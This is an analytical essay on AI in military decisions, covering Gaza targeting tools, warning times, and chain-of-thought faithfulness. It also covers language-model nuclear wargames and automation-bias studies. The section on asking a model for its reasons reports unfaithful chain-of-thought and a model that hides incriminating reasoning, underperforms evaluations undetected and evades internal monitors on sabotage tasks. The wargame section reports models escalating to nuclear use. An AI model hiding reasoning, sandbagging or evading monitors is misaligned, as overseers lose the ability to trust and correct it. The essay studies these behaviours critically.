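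Checking whether the target is male catches only one kind of error. It would reveal that the software had marked a woman, perhaps because she was using her brother's old phone, but it would almost never reveal that the software had marked the wrong man.

Judging by the officer's own figures, workload probably does not fully explain the 20 seconds, since even 90 such approvals would take only half an hour. The officer may have had other duties, and a real check of someone's identity could take far longer than ten minutes. Sources told +972 that before the war, analysts had to confirm that a person was a senior operative, cross-check his address and find out when he was at home. Still, someone who spent half an hour a day on life-and-death decisions could have spent two hours on them if commanders had wanted that.

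The same sources say that intelligence staff checked Lavender's list more closely at first, examining samples by hand for two weeks. The military stopped these checks when a sample reportedly showed that 90 per cent of the names were correct and, according to the sources, then treated the list almost as an order. If one name in ten was wrong throughout, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it, and the sample could not show which ones they were.

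The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) call the claim that these systems autonomously select targets "completely false". They describe Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence and say that a person's presence in it cannot by itself justify a strike. They say an analyst must examine Gospel's suggestions independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve any target the analyst identifies. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

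The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Yuval Abraham, who wrote the original investigation, and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli witnesses. In JNS's *No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm*, an unnamed military source said that a strike passes through five stages: intelligence work, planning, legal review, a commander's initial authorisation and a reassessment if new information arrives. The source said that the witnesses typically knew only the intelligence stage. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation, according to *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, a Jewish Chronicle opinion article hostile to the film.

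The number of witnesses is less impressive than it sounds. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports that they talk about a variety of subjects, so they do not all support the same claims. It also reports that the film offers no independent verification. The opposing five-stage account comes from a single source, who is also anonymous and speaks for the accused institution.

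Much of what the two sides say could be true at once, because the IDF mostly describe what their procedures require and the officers describe what they did. An officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds and approves it has formally identified a target, as the procedure requires. But the two sides contradict each other on some points, such as whether the rules allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior operative. Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* quotes the military's statement that binding directives never gave such automatic authorisation.

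The later stages would answer the officers' criticism only if someone rechecked who the target was. A planner chooses a bomb and estimates how many civilians are nearby, and a last look from a drone may show children entering the building, but neither step would reveal that a man is not in Hamas. The JNS source says that lawyers review the intelligence as well as the plan, which might reveal such a mistake if they examine the evidence and not just the analyst's conclusion. Logs could settle this by showing how long each file was open, which sources the reviewer opened and how many names each stage rejected. The IDF's public account contains no such figures.

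Some critics now see the cut-off score as a bigger problem than the 20 seconds. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their paper on Lavender. They say the system scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by their similarity to a small number of confirmed militants. The military then chooses a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. Rehak says that on days when the first set of targets had been hit and aircraft were still available, the military lowered the threshold until it had enough new targets.

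Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people score above 90, and 10 per cent of them are not militants. Another 10,000 score between 80 and 90, and 30 per cent of those are not militants. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 doubles the list and raises the share of errors from 10 to 20 per cent. Reviewers would see the same screen and make the same 20-second check that each target is male. A test at the old threshold, like the one that reportedly found 90 per cent accuracy, would not measure the accuracy of the longer list.

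Lavender's accuracy could also fall while the threshold stays the same. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* cites a Human Rights Watch analysis of Israeli military publications. Those publications describe methods that can treat frequent changes of phone or address as signs of membership in an armed group. Human Rights Watch could not establish exactly what data Lavender uses. If Lavender relies on such changes, it would have become less reliable as the war drove people from their homes and they borrowed each other's phones.

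Woodcock and Rehak rely on investigative journalism, including Abraham's, so they are not independent sources for what the military did. Rehak goes too far when he concludes that the targets never had a real basis, since many people with lower scores may still have been militants. But if the reporting is true, the number of available aircraft determined how much doubt the military accepted. More review time would help only if reviewers used it to find evidence outside the score and could reject names without someone lowering the threshold to replace them.

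Adding reviewers has a similar limit. Israeli veterans told the newspaper Haaretz that the military brought people without intelligence training into its Targeting Directorate after October 2023, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. Each of them raises N by one in the formula, but extra time alone does not enable someone who cannot recognise weak intelligence to check it.

### Does faster warning give leaders more time?

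If software finds a threat sooner, the people who have to respond should have longer to think. Whether they do depends on the rest of the schedule. Let T be the time from an event to the moment when a response would come too late, p the time to process the data, and e the time to carry out the response. The time left for deliberation is

d = T − p − e.

In a hypothetical case, a missile launcher leaves its shelter and will fire in 60 minutes. The staff need 30 minutes to process the data and the artillery needs 10 to respond, so the commander has 20 minutes to decide. New software cuts processing to 5 minutes, which gives him 45. But his superiors may want to hit launchers earlier and order him to strike within 35 minutes, which puts him back to 20. If the enemy has also bought faster software and can fire after 30 minutes, he has only 15, less than before either side bought software. If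 the artillery's response time stays the same, the commander gains time to decide only when processing time falls by more than the total time available does.

Armed forces have a reason to shorten T themselves. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that military officials speak of "decision advantage", which means processing information quickly enough to act before the opponent does. A commander who uses all the time saved to deliberate gains no such advantage. An opponent who expects faster attacks also has a reason to speed up, though this is a prediction from incentives and not every opponent would react this way. A militia without comparable software might hide its launchers better instead.

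The war in Gaza offers some evidence of what happens to the time that software saves. In October 2023 an Israeli colonel told The Jerusalem Post that AI had for the first time helped the military assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. The supply of targets no longer limited the number of strikes, so analysts could have spent longer checking targets without slowing the campaign. But one source, describing the work on Gospel's suggestions, told +972 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy. This is one war, though, and much of the evidence is the same disputed testimony.

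Getting data faster often doesn't help heads of government understand what an opponent intends. Dennis Phua, in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), uses China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024 as an example. Other governments could see the ships and aircraft, but the exercises might have been a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. Software can detect such movements in seconds, but governments still have to consult allies and compare explanations to work out what the movements mean, and that is hard to speed up.

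Phua worries mainly that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. Suppose a government receives an early warning of troop movements and sends its own troops to the border as a precaution. The neighbour sees them and sends more of its own. The software detects this new movement and issues a second warning, which seems to confirm the first even though the government's precaution caused it. Phua therefore suggests that leaders ask whether a response is visible to others, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments and whether it narrows their later options. Putting more analysts on shift would usually pass this test, but moving a division would not. He accepts that waiting is sometimes riskier than acting.

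The opposing argument is that machines do the tedious work and leave the judgement to people. The IDF say their tools let staff concentrate on assessment, verification and decisions. Drew Cukor described analysts who spent nearly all their time assembling data, which suggests that such tools could save a lot of time. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that faster analysis can help commanders weigh the likely harm to civilians, or help authorities warn people early enough to flee. The experiment with the alien medicines also supports using the software, since people with little time scored much better with advice than without it.

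I find this case most convincing where neither side can easily move the deadline.

The arrival time of a missile already in flight is fixed, so every second that software saves in processing radar data gives the people who must respond another second. The same applies to a nuclear alert, when leaders may have only minutes. The argument that software gives people more time is weaker for a list of buildings to bomb, because the commander sets the pace and can use the same software to increase it.

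Armed forces could measure which effect is stronger by recording when each recommendation arrives, when a reviewer opens it and when she decides, both before and after the new software comes into use. They could also plant known errors among the recommendations in exercises. If reviewers spend longer on each decision and catch more of the planted errors, the software has given them time to deliberate. If the number of recommendations per reviewer rises as fast as processing time falls, the time saved has gone into handling more recommendations. For political leaders, the useful measure is the time between a warning and the first response that a rival can see. Exercises that measure this would need to give both sides the software, or they would miss the effect of a rival speeding up.

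## Which outputs people can follow and which they can test before acting

Extra time helps only if a person can use it to learn something about the recommendation. She can sometimes test an output without following how the software reached it, as the patrol's report of a water tanker showed. But an argument that is easy to follow may lead to a conclusion that nobody can test in time.

### Why a system is hard to follow

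Suppose the officer's software used a short formula that gave a vehicle 41 points for a long cylinder, 30 for eight wheels and 20 for green paint. She could see why this vehicle scored 91. A modern image model instead combines the brightness of every pixel using millions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. She could print them all, but no single parameter stands for "cylinder", and she would learn almost nothing from reading a thousand of them.

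A system can also be opaque because it uses more inputs than a person can read, even if each step is simple. A warning that a neighbour is mobilising might rest on 4,000 intercepted messages. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need about 67 hours to read them all. She could check any particular message, but the decision would be due before she finished the full set.

Secrecy is a different obstacle because people could choose to remove it. Companies protect their code and training data, and armed forces classify their sources. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models' answers to questions about nuclear policy and found large differences. The researchers could not explain these differences, partly because the developers do not disclose how they trained the models. A ministry buying such a model could demand more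 disclosure in the contract, but it would still have to make sense of the model's millions of parameters.

The hardest case is a conclusion that rests on a pattern no expert has named. For example, software might predict that an army will attack within two days, based on a combination of fuel deliveries, radio silence and the spacing of parked lorries. Even if researchers isolated the pattern, analysts would not find it in any manual. It might reflect how that army prepares, or it might be an accident of the training examples, perhaps because most of the recorded attacks happened in summer. To find out, the analysts would have to check whether the pattern holds in new cases.

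### Asking the model for its reasons

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons, and many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These explanations may not overcome these obstacles, because a model generates them as it generates any other text, and a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

By 2023, researchers had evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two of the early experiments. In one, models picked answers because of superficial cues in the prompt and then justified them on other grounds. In the other, researchers cut the chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it, and models could still reach the right answer, so the written steps can't have determined the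 answer in those cases.

A common test since then uses a planted hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025 a team led by Yanda Chen reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mentioned the hint in 39 per cent of such cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8 per cent for the same model. The figure can vary with the questions, the hints and the rule for what counts as a mention, so neither number is a fixed property of the model.

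At either rate, people reading the model's reasoning are left with some doubt, because it may not mention a hint that changed the answer. Suppose a hint changes the answer in 20 cases out of 100. If the model mentions the hint in 74.8 per cent of those 20 cases, it mentions it in about 15 and leaves it out in about 5. That makes 85 answers with no mention of the hint, of which about 6 per cent depend on it. If the model mentions the hint in only 39 per cent of the 20 cases, that share rises to about 13 per cent.

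A commander can plant a hint without meaning to, for example by writing, "We think the launchers are in the eastern valley. Where are they?" Models can also give unfaithful reasons without a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such reasons in ordinary prompts, using signs such as contradictory answers to paired questions. If a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, it cannot have based both answers on the rivers' lengths, however good each argument sounds. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

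Newer models may not be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. The model's technical documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

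OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide something, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. So the results do not show that Astra would mislead an analyst who asks for its reasons in good faith. But they are a poor basis for any procedure that relies on reading a model's reasoning, since the next model may reveal less of it. Astra has a "looped" design, which runs data through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take this technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

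A model's stated reasons can still help staff who don't know whether they reflect how it reached its recommendation. If the model recommends a southern route and says that "the northern bridge is down", somebody can photograph the bridge to check. The staff will have found an error if the bridge is standing, but if it is down, they will have confirmed only that fact and not the whole recommendation.

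### Testing without following

Mathematics has the clearest cases of people testing what they cannot follow. Software can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof may run to 100,000 lines, and perhaps no mathematician understands why it works. A separate, much simpler program can check that every line obeys the rules. If they all do, the theorem holds, regardless of how the proof was produced. The person who asked for the proof still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because it may differ slightly from what she meant.

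Parts of a military plan can be checked in a similar way. Suppose software schedules 300 supply flights. A logistics officer cannot say why the software chose this schedule from billions of others, but a short program can confirm that no two aircraft need the same runway at once and that each carries enough fuel. Like the proof checker, the program tests only the conditions somebody wrote down. If nobody has entered the enemy's new missile battery, the schedule may pass even though it sends 20 aircraft over the battery.

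Conversely, a head of government can follow some arguments in a few seconds but has no way to test them before she acts. For example, an adviser may argue that a rival will back down because it backed down in the last two crises. She still could not test this argument beforehand if it came from perfectly transparent software.

### Now, in hours, or only by events

For someone who has to decide, it is therefore useful to sort outputs by when a test could give a result.

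People can test some outputs before acting, such as the label on the officer's vehicle, which a nearby patrol can confirm or correct in a minute. They can also test warnings of missiles already in flight if a different kind of sensor can confirm them in time. Being unable to see how the AI reached its output matters least in these cases, provided that someone does the check.

Staff can test other outputs if they have hours to do it. To find out whether the building in the port town is still an ammunition store, they might watch it with a drone for a day, trace the original entry or contact someone who lives nearby. If the test takes six hours and the commander sets a deadline of one, he must take the claim on trust.

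Leaders can test a third group of outputs only by seeing what happens. For example, the prediction "If we move a division to the border, the adversary will back down" is about a choice the adversary may not have made yet. An intercepted order could make the prediction more or less likely, but the government can test it directly only by moving the division. Even a withdrawal may not show that the prediction was right, because the adversary may have planned to withdraw anyway. If the government never sends the division, it never learns what would have happened.

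The probability in a forecast is also hard to test. If an AI predicts a 70 per cent chance that the adversary will back down, either outcome is consistent with the prediction. Weather forecasters can check such numbers because they make thousands of forecasts and can count how often it rains when they predict a 70 per cent chance. There is no such record for nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that strategists have no nuclear war between states to study, which is one reason they rely on wargames.

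### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to run such games with language models as the players. In each simulation that Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), one model played all eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The five models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each turn the model chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade deals to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes even from the neutral start, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control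 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which also describes similar results from 2025 with 12 newer models.

In the best-known later experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

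At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic strikes in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case.

| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
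|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, and at most they reduced the violence.

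GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games and lost every game against the other models. When games had a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have called it cautious.

The models' predictions help show whether software can tell a leader that an adversary will back down. In open-ended games, the predictions were fairly good. Claude's missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. But predictions failed at some of the decisive moments. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into total war. Threats also usually failed to make the other side retreat. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per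 cent of the time.

There are good reasons not to treat these numbers as forecasts of real nuclear use. The rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a player who makes a concession can expect to lose ground. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to GPT-5.2's change. Payne describes 21 games as too few for firm statistics on all his findings. A forum post parodied the press coverage with a headline based on the same data, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* than by an AI's decision, which is accurate but compares two cases with one.

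Panda and Reddie make a more basic objection. Wargames are a way to study how people judge and argue under pressure, they write, so a game without people provides data only about language models. They also doubt that the escalation is surprising, and their explanation is plausible but untested. Models learn from published texts, and the classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with far less on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and the doubts they express in private rarely reach the training data.

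Their objection rules out using the games to predict what two human leaders would do. It matters less to a government that wants advice from such a model, because that government needs to know how the model itself behaves. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, and that he is concerned about models that advise human strategists.

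The 151 scenarios that Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026 come closer to that setting. In each one, a model recommends one option from a list to a real state such as France or Pakistan. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

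That seems hard to square with nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games, but part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47.

The same low rate per answer would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of all games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since a player losing under rules that reward escalation faces a different problem from an adviser answering one question.

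The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Any staff could check for this quickly by asking the same question five times. If the answers range from talks to a nuclear threat, a commander who had asked only once would have received one of them more or less by chance. Agreement between runs proves much less, since the most consistent model on escalation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

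Changes that should be irrelevant, such as a change of language, can affect a model's advice even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a neighbour that could not retaliate. In a version where the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of the English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. The rate rose to 93 per cent when the English prompt also told the model to reason in English, and was 37 per cent when it told the model to reason in Japanese instead. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The prompt did not mention civilians and made launching a guaranteed win, so the rates are a poor guide to what models would advise in a real crisis. The differences between the rates are more informative,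 because the strategic situation was the same each time.

None of this shows whether a human adviser would do better. Jensen's team had no human answers or correct answers to compare with the models' answers. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American students in four simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of decisions in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' in about 17 to 33 per cent of decisions. By the second round, the models' choices were therefore almost no guide to the students', let alone to a foreign government's.

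### Prediction and judgement

If software cannot reliably predict what an adversary will do, perhaps people should use it only for the questions it can answer and answer the rest themselves. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, make an economic version of this argument. Machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that must accompany it. Since both may be scarce in war, they conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important.

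Prediction here means filling in missing information from what is known, and judgement means deciding how much the possible outcomes matter. The officer's vehicle shows the difference. Let p be the probability that it is a launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher and C the harm of striking a water tanker. Leaving aside the law, which may forbid the strike anyway, she should strike only if

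p·B > (1 − p)·C, or p > C / (B + C).

If she considers the harm 4 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 80 per cent, and the software's 91 per cent is enough. If she considers it 19 times as large, the threshold is 95 per cent and she should hold fire. The software can improve p, but she cannot learn how B compares with C from more data about vehicles.

The division of labour is already less clear than this suggests. Whoever sets the software to pass on everything above 80 per cent has decided how B compares with C, perhaps without realising it. The commander who receives the list does not see that decision.

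Software that proposes whole courses of action goes further, because it can't rank plans without some view of what matters. Suppose plan 1 would destroy eight launchers and kill an expected 20 civilians, while plan 2 would destroy six launchers and kill an expected two. The software scores each plan as launchers destroyed minus w times civilian deaths, and it puts plan 1 on top. Then

8 − 20w > 6 − 2w, so w < 1/9.

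The ranking treats one launcher as worth more than nine civilian lives. A commander who sees only "1. Recommended" has no reason to suspect this and may mistake the ranking for a prediction of which plan will work best.

With this formula, an engineer could at least look up w and change it, but a language model that writes a plan has no such number. Touchent's experiment suggests that its output still involves judgement. In the version where the country was certain to win, the rules fixed the outcome of launching and of not launching, so the model had almost nothing left to predict. The main question left was whether destroying the neighbour mattered, and the model's answer changed with the language it reasoned in.

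Goldfarb and Lindsay could rightly reply that the commander still chooses between the plans, and that his judgement matters more if the software's recommendations already contain unstated judgements. Nothing in these experiments contradicts that. But he can no longer use their distinction between prediction and judgement to identify which part of the work is his, because software that recommends a course of action now provides both.

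He can use the distinction to examine each part of the recommendation separately. If a drone is close enough, his staff can check now whether the eight launchers are where the plan puts them. They may need a few hours to establish whether the 20 civilians are still in the area. Only later events can show whether the enemy will retaliate. No observation, before or after the strike, could show him the right value of w, but his staff can ask the software to rank the plans again with a civilian death counting for twice as much, then ten times. If plan 2 moves to the top, the original order depended on a judgement that he may not share.

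## When people accept machine advice and when they reject it

Commanders must be willing to doubt a recommendation to examine it this closely, but they must also be willing to accept good advice to benefit from it. Two episodes in air defence show the dangers of trusting a system too little and too much. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser believed something that their own system's data contradicted, and in 2003 American missile crews trusted software that was wrong.

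### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on the airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines data from radar and other sensors, had tracked the plane since shortly after it left Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The captain fired about seven minutes after take-off.

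Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the crew's memories with Aegis's recordings. Crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily, with its transponder (a device that answers radar signals with an identifying code) sending a civilian code. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it. He wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

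*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. Fogarty's account does not quite support that. Aegis displayed altitude, speed and transponder codes, but people decided what the aircraft was, so there was no "airliner" label for them to reject. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a smaller display. One crewman also received a code associated with Iranian F-14s, probably because he had left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where a military aircraft was answering. The crew misread good data, but one of them also believed a misleading reading from the ship's own equipment.

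Iran's government rejected the explanation that the crew had made an honest mistake. The Navy investigated itself, and its published report did not make clear that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer in 1988, acknowledged in 1992 that it had been there. The altitude recordings are better evidence than the psychological explanation, because nobody measured what the crew expected to see.

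The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. Ten days later, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported on the Tornado in 2004, found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The aircraft did not respond to the signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the board,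 the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of Patriot operations across the whole war. It described a largely automatic procedure and operators who were trained to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have concerned friendly aircraft. This is only an illustration, because many of the flights never came near a Patriot battery. But it shows that an operator could be badly wrong to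 trust the next warning from software that is right about 99.99 per cent of aircraft.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame automation more than the British board did. They describe a complicated cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started it, and an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings made it easier. The board also blamed the aircraft's silence, the planning of flight routes and the battery's poor communications with other units. On both accounts, "automation bias" is an awkward name for what the crews did, because they relied on the software too heavily but their instructors had told them to rely on it.

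### A little knowledge of AI

These cases cannot show how common either error is, because investigators study decisions that ended in disaster. Horowitz and Kahn therefore ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries. The samples were representative of all adults in seven countries and of urban adults in China and Russia.

Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures, they judged ten more under time pressure, with some features partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. They read on the screen that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained.

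Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall as a person's background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience) increased. People who know nothing about a technology may fear it. Those who know a little may think they understand it and overlook its limits. People who know a lot should be better at telling when to question it. The experiment's results broadly fitted this prediction. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to it, people with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most.

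The experiment does not establish that learning about AI moves people along this curve, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI and did not change it. Someone who reads about AI may also be younger or more confident with computers than someone who doesn't. If learning does move people along the curve, a short introductory course could make a sceptical officer too trusting. Few people at the upper end of the curve scored well on knowledge, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The index gave knowledge a weight of one fifth, so a high score mostly reflected familiarity and experience.

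People were also more likely to follow an adviser when the screen described it as well tested. This would often be sensible in an armed force, but it means a contractor's claims about testing could affect how soldiers use a system even if the claims are false.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. The main results come from the five easier pictures, in which a person could confirm the answer by checking the picture against a guide.

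| AI advice on easier pictures | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate of such switches when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Coded as "algorithm aversion" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The second and third rows both show how often people followed wrong advice, but they use different denominators. In the second row, the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the trials counted, including the half or so in which the AI's advice was right. In the third row, the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a statistical model of 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Excluding the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the rates. The third row is more useful for someone who wants to know what happens when the software makes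 a mistake.

Even these rates may understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because the denominator apparently includes people who had already given the AI's wrong answer before seeing its advice and so could not switch to it.

#### What the 44 per cent may contain

The trial counts suggest a different reading of the algorithm aversion figures, which seem to show that cadets and civilians both rejected good advice in nearly half of the trials.

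Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The AI's advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted about half of the first answers, regardless of the participant's skill. Cadets received AI advice in 44 per cent of their 2,360 trials, and half of the pictures were easier ones, so they had about 519 easier trials with AI advice. By the same calculation, civilians had about 1,580. If only contradictions counted, the totals should be about 260 and 790. The published totals are 516 and 1,592, close to the totals for all easier trials with AI advice.

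If that is what they are, the "aversion" figure probably includes cadets who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and had no reason to change anything. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, so 229 cases of aversion would mean that cadets kept their first answer in 89 per cent of those 258. In the practice round the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. If they were equally accurate in these trials, they would have agreed with the AI's correct advice about 199 times and disagreed with it about 59 times. They switched to the right answer in about 29 of those 59 trials, which leaves perhaps 30 real rejections of good advice instead of 229.

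For civilians, who were right only 52 per cent of the time in practice, the same estimate gives about 382 disagreements with correct advice and 304 rejections. By this estimate, cadets accepted a needed correction about half the time and civilians about a fifth of the time. The published conclusion, however, is that the two groups did not differ in aversion.

These estimates are rough. The practice round had no time limit, so cadets were probably less accurate in the real trials, and each mistake would have given them another chance to reject good advice. The explanation is also inferred from published totals. Counting the trials in which the participant and the AI disagreed could confirm or refute it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone who keeps an answer may simply be confident in it, so their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from trust in oneself.

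#### What good use of this advice would look like

Let *h* be the chance that a person's first answer is right and *a* the chance that the advice is right. If there are two possible answers and the two make their mistakes independently, then when they disagree the advice is right with probability

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

For a cadet with *h* = 0.77 and an adviser that is right half the time, this comes to 0.23, so she should keep her own answer unless a second look at the picture changes her mind. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, it comes to 0.73 and she should usually switch. A cadet who never changed an answer would therefore have done well in this experiment but badly with a good system. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether people can use valuable advice, though it is a fair test of whether they resist worthless advice.

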